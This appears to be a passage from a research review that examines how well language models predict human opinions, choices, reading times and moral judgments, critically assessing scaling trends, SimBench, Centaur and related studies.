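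The researchers also tested how well the released models' general capability scores predicted their loss on each task. These scores captured 62% of the variation in benchmark results. The *r*² was 0.60 for Canadian survey answers but only 0.080 for Myanmar and 0.064 for Pakistan, so a model's general capability barely predicted how well it would do on opinion in those two countries. Scores on commonsense reasoning benchmarks correlated most strongly with loss on the Canadian answers, at −0.78 and −0.73, compared with −0.38 for a programming benchmark.

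In the controlled runs, however, loss on Myanmar's survey answers fell steadily as compute rose, with an *r*² of 0.9. Both results make sense if developers differ in how much text about Myanmar they train on. Extra compute lets a model learn more from a fixed body of text, but a high score on exams and commonsense puzzles is weak evidence that the text included much about Myanmar. The safety argument is about capable models in general, so the result for exam and puzzle scores is more relevant to it.

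### Populations that the training text rarely mentions

To check whether coverage explains the differences between regions, Ziems and colleagues counted mentions of ten large cities per region in a sample of 1 billion tokens from DCLM. They left out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, which is a city in both India and Pakistan. Cities in Canada appeared 27,107 times, in China 15,235, in Pakistan 3,627 and in Myanmar 761. Regions with more mentions tended to have a closer link between general capability and survey prediction. The strength of this link had a correlation of 0.7 with the logarithm of the counts, and the rank correlation was 0.8.

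The paper lists counts for only eight regions. With eight points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. The released models also trained on their developers' own data, so the DCLM counts are only a rough proxy for their training data.

Held and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they counted speakers rather than city names and repeated the test on three training collections. Their models predicted written English from ten countries outside the United States, and loss fell for every country as compute grew. But relative to American English, Canadian English gained 0.3% to 0.5% with each tenfold increase in compute, Sri Lankan English lost 0.5% to 0.9%, and Nigerian English lost 0.3% to 0.8%. Predictions improved faster for countries with more English speakers online, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84. This supports the view that extra compute helps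 most with people who are well represented in the training text, although predicting how people write is a different task from predicting what they believe.

So predictions for a population can improve with scale and still fall further behind predictions for other populations. The same may be true of individuals with uncommon views, although neither study tested that.

### Where scale did little

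The psychology experiments vary even more than the regions. The table gives *r*² for three relationships in eight of the experiments. The first column comes from the controlled runs and the other two from the released models.

| Experiment | Compute and loss | Loss and accuracy | Capability and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with stable, independent rewards | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Search through a large grid of rewards | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
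| Learning categories, with and without amnesia | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Related tasks that may need different strategies | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Choices between risky gambles | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Exploration and impatience | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Bandit with correlated rewards | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve predictions in at least a third of the experiments. In one of these, the bandit with correlated rewards, loss did not fall as compute increased. In seven others, loss and accuracy were only weakly related, with an *r*² below 0.3. A model's probabilities can improve while its accuracy stays the same, so "did not scale" is too harsh for some of these results.

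The researchers looked for features that the weak cases share, and one is the structure of the rewards. When rewards are correlated, the points from one option help predict the points from others, which people and models may exploit with different shortcuts. According to the paper, the four experiments that scaled best all had independent and stable rewards. This is wrong for the grid search by Charley Wu and colleagues (2018), where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards, so correlation can't be the whole explanation. More capable released models also did somewhat better on the bandit that showed no gain from compute (*r*² = 0.36), so the models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP may have been too small to show progress.

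In two experiments on choices between gambles, the models' predictions improved only weakly with compute. Ziems and colleagues point out that one person's measured attitude to risk can change from session to session. Without an estimate of the noise ceiling, we can't tell whether the weak trends reflect this inconsistency or the models' failure to learn how people treat risk.

Unusual populations are another proposed cause. Compute had no statistically significant effect on predictions in a study of people with schizophrenia. In the study that included people with amnesia, loss fell reliably with compute but was almost unrelated to general capability. The researchers also count the experiment on exploration and impatience as a case of an unusual population, because it concerns differences in how people discount future rewards. But its participants were psychology students in Arizona, and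 the experiment with the best overall fit tested Princeton students on the same choice between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. Arizona students are not obviously a rarer population, so the trait under study may explain the difference.

### The fine-tuning check

A small base model might fail on these tasks only because it can't work out from a prompt what the experiment involves. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, should remove that obstacle. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion) on 16 million tokens of Psych-101. They tested the models on participants who were not in the training data, in the five weakest tasks (the last five in the table) and two that had scaled well.

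Larger models did significantly better on both tasks that had scaled well. Of the five that had scaled weakly, only one, exploration and impatience, improved significantly with size. The researchers conclude that this task's weak trend came from a mismatch between general web text and these participants, and that models can represent the behaviour once they have suitable data. Of the other four tasks, three stayed flat and one moved up and down without a pattern.

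These four results make it less likely that larger models would succeed just by understanding the prompt better. They are weaker evidence that size makes no difference, because the held-out set contained only 520 transcripts, an average of about three per experiment in Psych-101, and a sample that small can miss a modest gain. The largest model also had only 16 times as many parameters as the smallest.

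### How far the lines can be extended

Ziems and colleagues combined their two stages to estimate how much compute future gains would need. The best released model was right 72% of the time on the bandit task with stable, independent rewards, and they estimate that 40 times the compute would bring it to 90%. That accuracy is reachable only if the noise ceiling is at least 90%.

Their boldest estimate is for Myanmar. The best divergence that any released model achieved there was 0.48, and the fitted slope was −0.25. They divide one by the other to get 1.92 tenfold increases, or 10^1.92 ≈ 83 times the compute, after which the divergence should approach zero. (India, the best-predicted region, had a divergence of 0.23.)

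This calculation assumes that the divergence falls by a fixed 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. Such a line eventually falls below zero, but a KL divergence can't be negative. A power law never reaches zero. If −0.25 is the power law's exponent, 83 times the compute would reduce the divergence from 0.48 to about 0.16. If the power law's initial slope is instead a drop of 0.25 per tenfold increase, the result is about 0.18. A divergence of 0.16 is as bad as forecasting 42% yes for a group in which 70% say yes.

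Even the straight-line extrapolation is imprecise. With seven points and an *r*² of 0.9, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.15 to −0.35, so the line would reach zero after a 24-fold to 1,300-fold increase in compute.

Sampling noise also sets a minimum expected divergence. Even a model that knew the exact distribution of opinion in a group would have an expected divergence of about (*k* − 1)/(2*n*) from a random sample of *n* people answering a question with *k* options. This is 0.05 for four options and 30 people, the smallest group that Ziems and colleagues scored. The minimum is lower for larger groups but never zero.

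The estimates for Americans' Changing Lives are far less optimistic. The best released model, Yi 1.5 34B, reached 65% accuracy with a loss of 0.9. Gaining five more points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which Ziems and colleagues calculate would take over 1,000 times the compute. Yi has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand times that is about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 20 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026) give for Llama 3 in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*.

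The researchers add that accuracy on this task would top out at 77% if current trends continue, but this is not a real ceiling. They appear to have extended their linear fit between loss and accuracy to zero loss, since removing the remaining 0.9 of loss at 5 points per 0.36 adds 12.5 points to 65%. But at zero log loss, the model would give every actual answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The trend therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss. The true limit depends on how predictable people's later answers are.

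All these estimates take a slope from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and apply it to models like Yi, which used about 7,000 times as much compute. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge the risk and offer their figures as rough magnitudes rather than precise forecasts. In support, they cite a project whose scaling laws extrapolated by a factor of 300 with an error as low as 0.2%. But that project trained its models on an English-heavy web mixture with no multilingual coverage, according to a model card, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), so its accuracy offers little reassurance about the estimates for Myanmar.

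Small training runs can also exaggerate the benefit of further compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.9% of the training settings tried on a model with 4 million parameters came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Held and colleagues used a rule to adapt one well-tuned configuration to each model, because a full search would have taken too much compute. If that left their smallest models furthest from their best achievable loss, the fitted lines are too steep.

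Predicting accuracy from loss adds more uncertainty. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language-model tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. That paper related performance to a model's loss on general text. Ziems and colleagues use the loss on the task itself, which should be a better guide, but their fits are still weak for a third of the psychology experiments.

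The controlled results cover only base models and questions with a short list of answers. Ziems and colleagues don't expect pretraining compute alone to predict how well reasoning models or models that can search simulate people, and they leave open-ended surveys and conversations to future work. An assistant, by contrast, has usually been through post-training and often has to infer what its principal wants from a few ordinary sentences, without a list of options.

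## Released models compared on surveys and behavioural experiments

The models in the controlled runs are much smaller than those people use, and none had post-training. Comparisons of released models include larger, post-trained models but lack experimental control. *SimBench* (2025), the broadest such comparison, converted 20 datasets into one multiple-choice format and tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The human participants in these datasets came from more than 130 countries. Depending on the dataset, they answered opinion surveys, chose between gambles, described their own personalities, rated jokes or guessed the answers to factual questions.

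Every forecast is about a group. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, such as American crowdworkers. The other has 6,343 about people who share one characteristic, such as age bracket or religion.

### A score relative to guessing

The score compares a forecast with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

*S* = 100 × (1 − *d*(people, forecast) / *d*(people, uniform guess))

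Here *d* is the distance between two answer distributions, calculated as half the sum of the gaps between their shares. Suppose people split 70/30 between two answers. The uniform guess of 50/50 is 0.20 away, while a forecast of 60/40 is 0.10 away and scores 50. A forecast of 90/10 has the right majority but is also 0.20 away, so it scores 0. A forecast of 100/0 scores −50.

When people split evenly, the uniform guess is perfect and the formula would divide by zero. The researchers therefore divide by the average distance of the uniform guess over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.35, the 60/40 forecast in the example scores 71, while the 90/10 forecast and the uniform guess both score 43. The uniform guess averages 0 over a dataset, so the scores are meaningful only as averages.

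The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Its forecasts were on average 0.19 away from people's answers, compared with 0.35 for the uniform guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess.

Sampling error would keep even a perfect forecaster from scoring 100. Choices13k, the dataset of gambles, averages only 17 responses per question. If the true split on every question were 70/30, a forecaster who knew this would still miss the observed share by almost 9 points on average and score under 60. The large opinion surveys had at least 300 respondents per group, which reduces the average miss to about 2 points. SimBench reports that models did worse on choices than on stated opinions, and interprets this as a gap between predicting what people say and what they do. For the gambles, at least part of that gap may be sampling noise.

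### Gains with size

Four model families came in several sizes. The table shows the scores for three of them, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Scores from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, post-trained | 3B: −12.0, 7B: 6.4, 14B: 20.8, 32B: 23.8, 72B: 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.5B: −3.0, 1.5B: 5.3, 3B: 8.8, 7B: 8.8, 14B: 11.9, 32B: 12.3, 72B: 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 8B: −0.2, 70B: 16.6, 405B: 28.4 |
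| Llama 3.1, base | 8B: 4.1, 70B: 1.2 |
| Gemma 3, post-trained | 4B: −1.9, 12B: 18.6, 27B: 18.3 |
| Gemma 3, base | 1B: −16.2, 4B: −0.7, 12B: 7.7, 27B: 5.5 |

The researchers describe the trend as log-linear. The post-trained Llama models fit that description, gaining 16 to 18 points per tenfold increase in size across both steps. Qwen fits it less well, since doubling the post-trained model from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14 points and the next fivefold increase added only 7. Gemma stopped improving at 12 billion parameters.

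The decline among Llama base models may be an artefact of compression. To save memory, the researchers stored the weights of the 70-billion-parameter base models at lower precision than those of smaller ones. In a check on part of the benchmark, this kind of compression raised the average distance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.262 to 0.272. That increase of 0.010 is larger than the 70-billion-parameter base model's disadvantage of 0.004.

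Extra computation when answering made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.8 with low reasoning effort and 29.0 with high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Instructions to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. The researchers suspect that explicit reasoning produces more deliberate answers than people give, since people often rely on rules of thumb.

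Forecasts also got worse when the prompt named a demographic group. The five best models lost 1.3 to 4.6 points compared with their forecasts for the general population on the same questions. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points). The researchers picked questions on which groups differ most, so the loss on an ordinary survey question is probably smaller.

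Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. The researchers concluded that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on specialised problem-solving. Eight models are too few to establish this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. The result still supports a link between general capability and predicting people on average, but an average over many countries can hide cases like Myanmar and Pakistan, where Ziems and colleagues found almost no link.

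Contamination could also explain part of the link. The researchers argue against this because the raw data are stored in statistical file formats that web crawlers rarely capture, and because even the best models score only about 60 on a well-known set of American opinion questions. However, a model that had imperfectly memorised published reports of the results could also score 60. The researchers also count the steady gains with size as evidence against contamination, but better recall in larger models would produce the same pattern.

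### Models from 2026

SimBench covers models released up to April 2025. Studies of newer models give little sign that progress in general capability has continued to improve survey forecasts. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer eight two-sided questions as 640 invented people. The share choosing each side differed from the real survey results by an average of 31 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 30 for its much older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. DeepSeek-V4.1 came closest, at 23 points.

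*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 language models on a workplace survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. Each model received profiles of 100 of the employees and answered all 68 questions in the role of each one. In 5 of 10 product lines, the newest release scored below an earlier one by more than sampling noise could explain, and it did not score clearly higher in any of the ten. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score, 0.51 out of 1, while the older gpt-5.4-mini scored 0.74.

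Their score is a weighted average of five components. About 70% of the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-5.4-mini comes from one component, which measures whether the simulated answers reproduce a statistical pathway in the human data, in which attitudes to change affect job performance through engagement. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.11 on it and gpt-5.4-mini scored 0.93. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that this component is the least stable of the five. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher on the component that compares answer shares, 0.69 to 0.66. The study is better evidence that newer models have not clearly improved than that they have become worse.

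Both studies took a single answer from the model for each simulated person, and such answers tend to be too uniform. All nine models in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) left out some answer options that respondents to the European Social Survey had used. Newer models seem to do better when they can answer in percentages. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 how demographic groups differ on recent opinion questions. The models got the direction of the difference right about 79% to 83% of the time, with half credit when they predicted no difference, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. The average distance from the true answers was only about 0.06, but the task seems much easier than SimBench's. The models apparently started from the national result, since they gave exactly the national figure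 for 14% to 20% of the group differences.

A new class of *decision models* returns a probability for every option instead of text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested fourteen of them, and the results depended heavily on the format of the answer. When they rounded each forecast to a single answer, 13 of the 14 scored below gpt-5.4-mini. Averaging the probabilities over respondents instead brought the results much closer to people's actual answer shares. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) also reports that the best decision models matched answers to two questions about consumer spending better than general language models did.

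### What post-training changes

SimBench compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that the effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. It measured disagreement by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options. On a yes-or-no question, a 95/5 split has an entropy of about 0.29, and a 76/24 split about 0.8.

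Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank as entropy rose and disappeared at around 0.8, above which post-training lowered scores. The correlation between entropy and the benefit was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which smooth out most of the variation between individual questions. A regression on individual questions that also accounted for the model and dataset explained only 17% of the variation in forecast error.

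The researchers attribute the pattern to the different aims of the two training stages. Pretraining minimises the KL divergence from the training text to the model, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write. The model therefore learns to give some probability to everything people write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to a target distribution that favours high-reward answers. This divergence can stay fairly low even if the model produces only one kind of good answer.

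That account is incomplete for multiple-choice questions, because a network can easily match any probabilities over two options, which makes the divergence zero in both directions. The target itself may do more to narrow the answers. In the standard form of this training, the target multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If a base model gives two answers 70% and 30%, and the reward multiplies the odds of the first by *e*² (about 7.4), the target becomes roughly 95/5. A standard reward model gives an answer the same reward whoever is judging, so even a modest majority preference can turn into near-certainty.

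To separate the benefits of post-training from its drawbacks, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Post-training added 4.7 points overall. They attribute a loss of 1.7 points to less varied forecasts and a gain of 6.5 points to everything else, such as better understanding of the instructions.

But "everything else" includes a change in how they questioned the models. For base models, they read off the probability of each option's letter as the next token, while they asked post-trained models for a percentage for each option. When they read off token probabilities from the post-trained models too, the scores were much lower for every model they checked, and often far below zero. So some of the apparent gain from post-training may come from asking for percentages.

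The format of the question alone can make a large difference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) put questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, to the same models in different ways. The models' divergence from people's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match, was between 0.011 and 0.023 when they were asked for the whole distribution of answers, and between 0.056 and 0.090 when they were asked for single answers. A post-trained model can apparently report that people disagree even though its own answers have become uniform.

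Uninformed guessing could also explain part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions. If people split 55/45, an uninformed model that forecasts 50/50 is off by only 5 points, while a better-informed model that forecasts 70/30 is off by 15. Base models as a group scored no higher than 16, so their success on such questions doesn't necessarily show detailed knowledge of who disagrees.

### Centaur: fine-tuning on human choices

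Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the millions of recorded choices in Psych-101. This trained the resulting model, *Centaur*, to give the answers that people gave, whereas post-training teaches a model to give good answers. Such a model is usually compared with *cognitive models*, each a small set of equations that a psychologist has designed for one kind of task, for example to describe how people update their expectations after each reward. Centaur predicted individual choices better than the existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments.

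Centaur's training data excluded the participants in that comparison but included most of the experiments. To serve as a general model of behaviour, it would also have to predict people well in unfamiliar situations. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the dataset but dispute that Centaur contributes much to a theory of the mind. In tests of short-term memory, where people typically recall about seven digits, Centaur recalled as many as 256. When prompted, it also produced reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reported that several other cognitive scientists doubted whether its results would generalise.

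*Not Even Wrong* reports that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in their 2024 preprint but tempered the claim in the published 2025 paper. The comment itself argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. A model doesn't need to work as the mind does to predict what people do. But the memory and reaction-time results still matter for prediction, because they show that a model can be accurate on one set of experiments and behave very unrealistically on another.

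SimBench provides a broader test of transfer, since most of its questions have little in common with laboratory tasks. Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model it came from and 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained Llama of the same size. Fine-tuning on human choices therefore helped, though less than general post-training did. Its advantage was on divisive questions, where it kept the base model's varied forecasts. Centaur's smaller version, Minitaur, has only 8 billion parameters but scored 14.5, so size did not help here. (The difference in precision between the large and small base models may have contributed, and the post-trained Llama again had the benefit of answering in percentages.)

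### Predicting the results of experiments

A *treatment effect* is the difference an intervention makes to people's average response. If support for a policy averages 52% among people who read a message about it and 48% among people who don't, the message has an effect of 4 percentage points. Predicting these effects is harder than predicting opinion, because a model whose forecasts are based only on the policy's overall popularity would predict the same support in both groups.

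For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 the experimental materials and had it simulate the responses of people with varied demographic profiles. They predicted each effect by subtracting the average simulated response in one condition from that in another. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy had improved with successive generations of OpenAI's models. For studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so memory of published findings cannot explain the result. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, adds that GPT-4 was in many cases more reliable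 than human experts. She also cites work on economic field experiments, in which models predicted many outcomes but did poorly on those involving gender, ethnicity and social norms.

These correlations are calculated across experiments, and they don't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) reports that rescaling GPT-4's predictions reduced their squared error, although rescaling leaves the correlation unchanged. If predictions are all three times too large, a researcher can still use them to find which of several messages works best, but not to judge whether the best message is worth its cost.

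The precision of the human studies also limits what a match can show. Suppose an experiment measures an effect of 3 points with a standard error of 2. By the criterion in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, such a study cannot confirm agreement to within less than 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 points. A forecast of no effect would be 3 points off, which is within that margin, so the study could not distinguish a model that ignored the intervention from one that predicted its effect exactly.

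Exaggeration is greater when researchers use *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual responses. If a treatment raises the average on a five-point scale by 0.3 and people's responses have a standard deviation of 1.2, Cohen's *d* is 0.25. If a model predicts the same rise but its simulated people nearly all answer alike, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *d* is 1.5.

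Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, found errors of this size in recent frontier models. They tested the models on 25 effects from studies that they had not used to train their own model, Chiron. The frontier models' estimates of the effect size *d* were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, and Chiron's were off by 0.22. They had trained Chiron on 63 other experiments to reproduce the spread of human responses as well as the averages, so the comparison is stronger evidence that this training helps than that general models lack the knowledge. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that simulations often find effects where the human studies found none.

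The same imbalance between averages and spread appears in a preregistered test on new survey questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model used respondents' 2025 answers to simulate their answers to 22 questions in a 2026 survey. It ranked the questions' average answers well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 for predictions based on the closest question from the previous year. For the variance of the answers, the model's rank correlation was only 0.31, lower than the 0.43 for the previous year's questions.

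One question in that survey, whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, had also been asked a year earlier. The average answer rose from 0.36 in 2025 to 0.62 in 2026, but the model predicted 0.36 again because every simulated respondent repeated the earlier answer. An accurate record of someone's past behaviour can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change.

### When stronger models fit people worse

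Some human behaviour comes from mistakes, limited memory or inattention, so a model that performs a task better than people do may predict their behaviour on it poorly. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this for decisions by asking models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict people's choices between gambles in the Choices13k dataset.

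One question in that dataset offers a choice between two machines. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The average payout is $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B, so someone maximising expected value would choose A. A person who dislikes any chance of losing might reasonably choose B. Liu and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to expected-value maximisation than people's choices were.

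They also found that people make a similar error about each other. When the researchers asked models and people to infer someone's preferences from that person's choices, the models' inferences correlated highly with people's. The models had apparently learned how people expect others to behave rather than how others actually behave. More training on text in which people explain each other's actions might therefore strengthen the error. The later SimBench results suggest that more reasoning doesn't correct it, although those results cover many tasks and don't isolate gambles.

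Another example is a "hyper-accuracy distortion" on factual questions, which Madden describes. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found it in 2023 when they had language models play the participants in classic experiments. The simulated people's answers clustered closer to the truth than real people's do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* concludes from tests with repeated and reworded questions that a more consistent model can also be less faithful to people, who sometimes contradict themselves.

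The clearest evidence of larger models predicting people worse comes from research on reading. People slow down at words they don't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6. They then fit a regression that predicts reading times from surprisal and simpler properties such as word length.

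*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, 2023) compared five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Within each family, larger models always predicted the text better but reading times worse. The larger models' errors in predicting reading times were largest on names. For example, a large model's training text may contain a politician's full name thousands of times, so the model might give the surname a probability of 1/4, or a surprisal of 2 bits. It would then underestimate how much a reader who barely remembers the politician slows down at the surname.

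In a second paper from 2023, Oh and Schuler followed models through training. The fit to reading times improved until the models had seen about 2 billion tokens and then declined, which suggests that a model's knowledge of text reaches a roughly human level during training and then exceeds it. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models in several languages and found an apparently contrary result, that better models fitted reading times better, but their models may not have reached the point where the fit starts to decline. A 2024 follow-up by Oh, Shisen Yue and Schuler traced the decline mainly to rare words, which large models learn to predict much better than readers can.

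Tong Liu, Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg (2024) corrected part of the problem without using a smaller model. They spread the model's probabilities more evenly over the possible words before calculating surprisal, which improved the fit to reading times. These reading studies used a model's word probabilities as a substitute for a reader's expectations. None asked a large model to predict how long a person would spend on each word, a task in which it could account for the reader's more limited knowledge.

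## Moral judgments

A widely discussed study appeared to support Barnett's claim that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad almost as well as an average person. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) took 464 short descriptions of behaviour from five psychology papers. The behaviours ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They gave GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios as examples and had it rate each of the 464 from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

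Dillion and colleagues called this "just one anecdote" and suggested that morality might be an easy case. Moral judgments depend heavily on features that are easy to spot in text, such as an intentional act or a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

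A high correlation on scenarios like these requires little moral insight. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, published new human ratings of 30 of them on a scale from −4 to 4. Sixteen are good deeds with average ratings between 2.4 and 3.4, and fourteen are bad deeds with average ratings between −3.5 and −2.0. A predictor that gave every good deed the same positive rating and every bad deed the same negative rating would correlate with these averages at 0.99. The full set may require finer distinctions, but sorting good deeds from bad probably accounts for much of the 0.95 correlation as well.

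Averages also hide disagreement. If half of the raters give an act −4 and half give it 4, the average is 0, the same as if everyone had given it 0. The spread of ratings on the 30 scenarios implies that one participant's ratings would correlate with the averages at only about 0.87. A model can therefore match the averages better than most participants do without predicting how any one participant differs from them.

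### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues used the 30 scenarios to test whether models respond to what a sentence means. They changed a few words in each scenario, or sometimes a single letter, so that it described a different act. About 187 Americans rated the original versions, about as many rated the new ones, and four models rated both.

In one original scenario, a person works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. In the new version, the prisoners are *rightfully* convicted. People's average rating fell to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, at 3.81. People also disagreed strongly about the new version, with a standard deviation of 2.93 points, compared with 0.07 across GPT-4o-mini's ten answers.

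| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54, so using their original ratings to predict the reworded ones would have scored the same, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini. Llama and Centaur did a little better than this baseline. GPT-4o-mini is newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet its ratings changed less. Fine-tuning on millions of human choices gave Centaur no clear advantage over the Llama model it came from.

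Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the new sentences made little sense. One had a person rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and another had an elderly mosquito missing an elevator. New participants found the new sentences more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement reduced the difference to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

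That adjustment leaves the question open, because with only 30 pairs the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the original gap. Sampling error in the human averages can't explain much of the gap either, because with 187 raters an average is typically off by less than 0.2 points. The prisoner sentence is also clear, as is another in which traps set for stray cats become traps for rats. People's average rating for the trap sentence rose from −2.78 to 1.24 with that change, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.96 to −1.59.

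The reply's better evidence comes from 72 newly reworded scenarios that people found about as clear as the originals. The rewording changed how much an act helped or harmed, whether it was intentional, or how vulnerable the victim was. Four models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.89 and 0.95, and the models' errors were not significantly larger than on the original versions. Models can evidently judge many scenarios they have not seen before. But Dillion and colleagues changed the features that the 2023 paper had described as easy for models to detect, and telling good acts from bad again raises a model's score.

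Across all 144 scenarios, OpenAI's newer models had lower mean squared error, which fell from 1.92 for GPT-3.5 to 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.00 for GPT-5. Qwen-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the lowest error, 0.57, but GPT-5 had the highest correlation, 0.97. The two measures can disagree because consistently exaggerated ratings increase the error without reducing the correlation. All four models had errors well above the minimum set by noise in the human ratings. When the researchers split the human raters into random halves, the two averages differed by 0.23 points on a typical scenario, which implies that a perfect predictor would have a mean squared error of about 0.02.

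### The Moral Machine

The most extensive comparisons of moral judgment across model sizes use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from participants around the world. In each scenario, a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident, and the participant chooses the preferable of two outcomes. The outcomes vary in nine factors, including the number of characters, their ages, whether they are humans or pets, and whether they are crossing legally.

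Researchers measure the influence of each factor by its *average marginal component effect*, the change in the chance of being spared when that factor alone changes. If people spare the humans in 80% of choices between humans and pets, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is about the value in the human data. The distance between a model and people is then

*D* = √Σ(*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)²

where *m*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the model's and people's effects for factor *i*.

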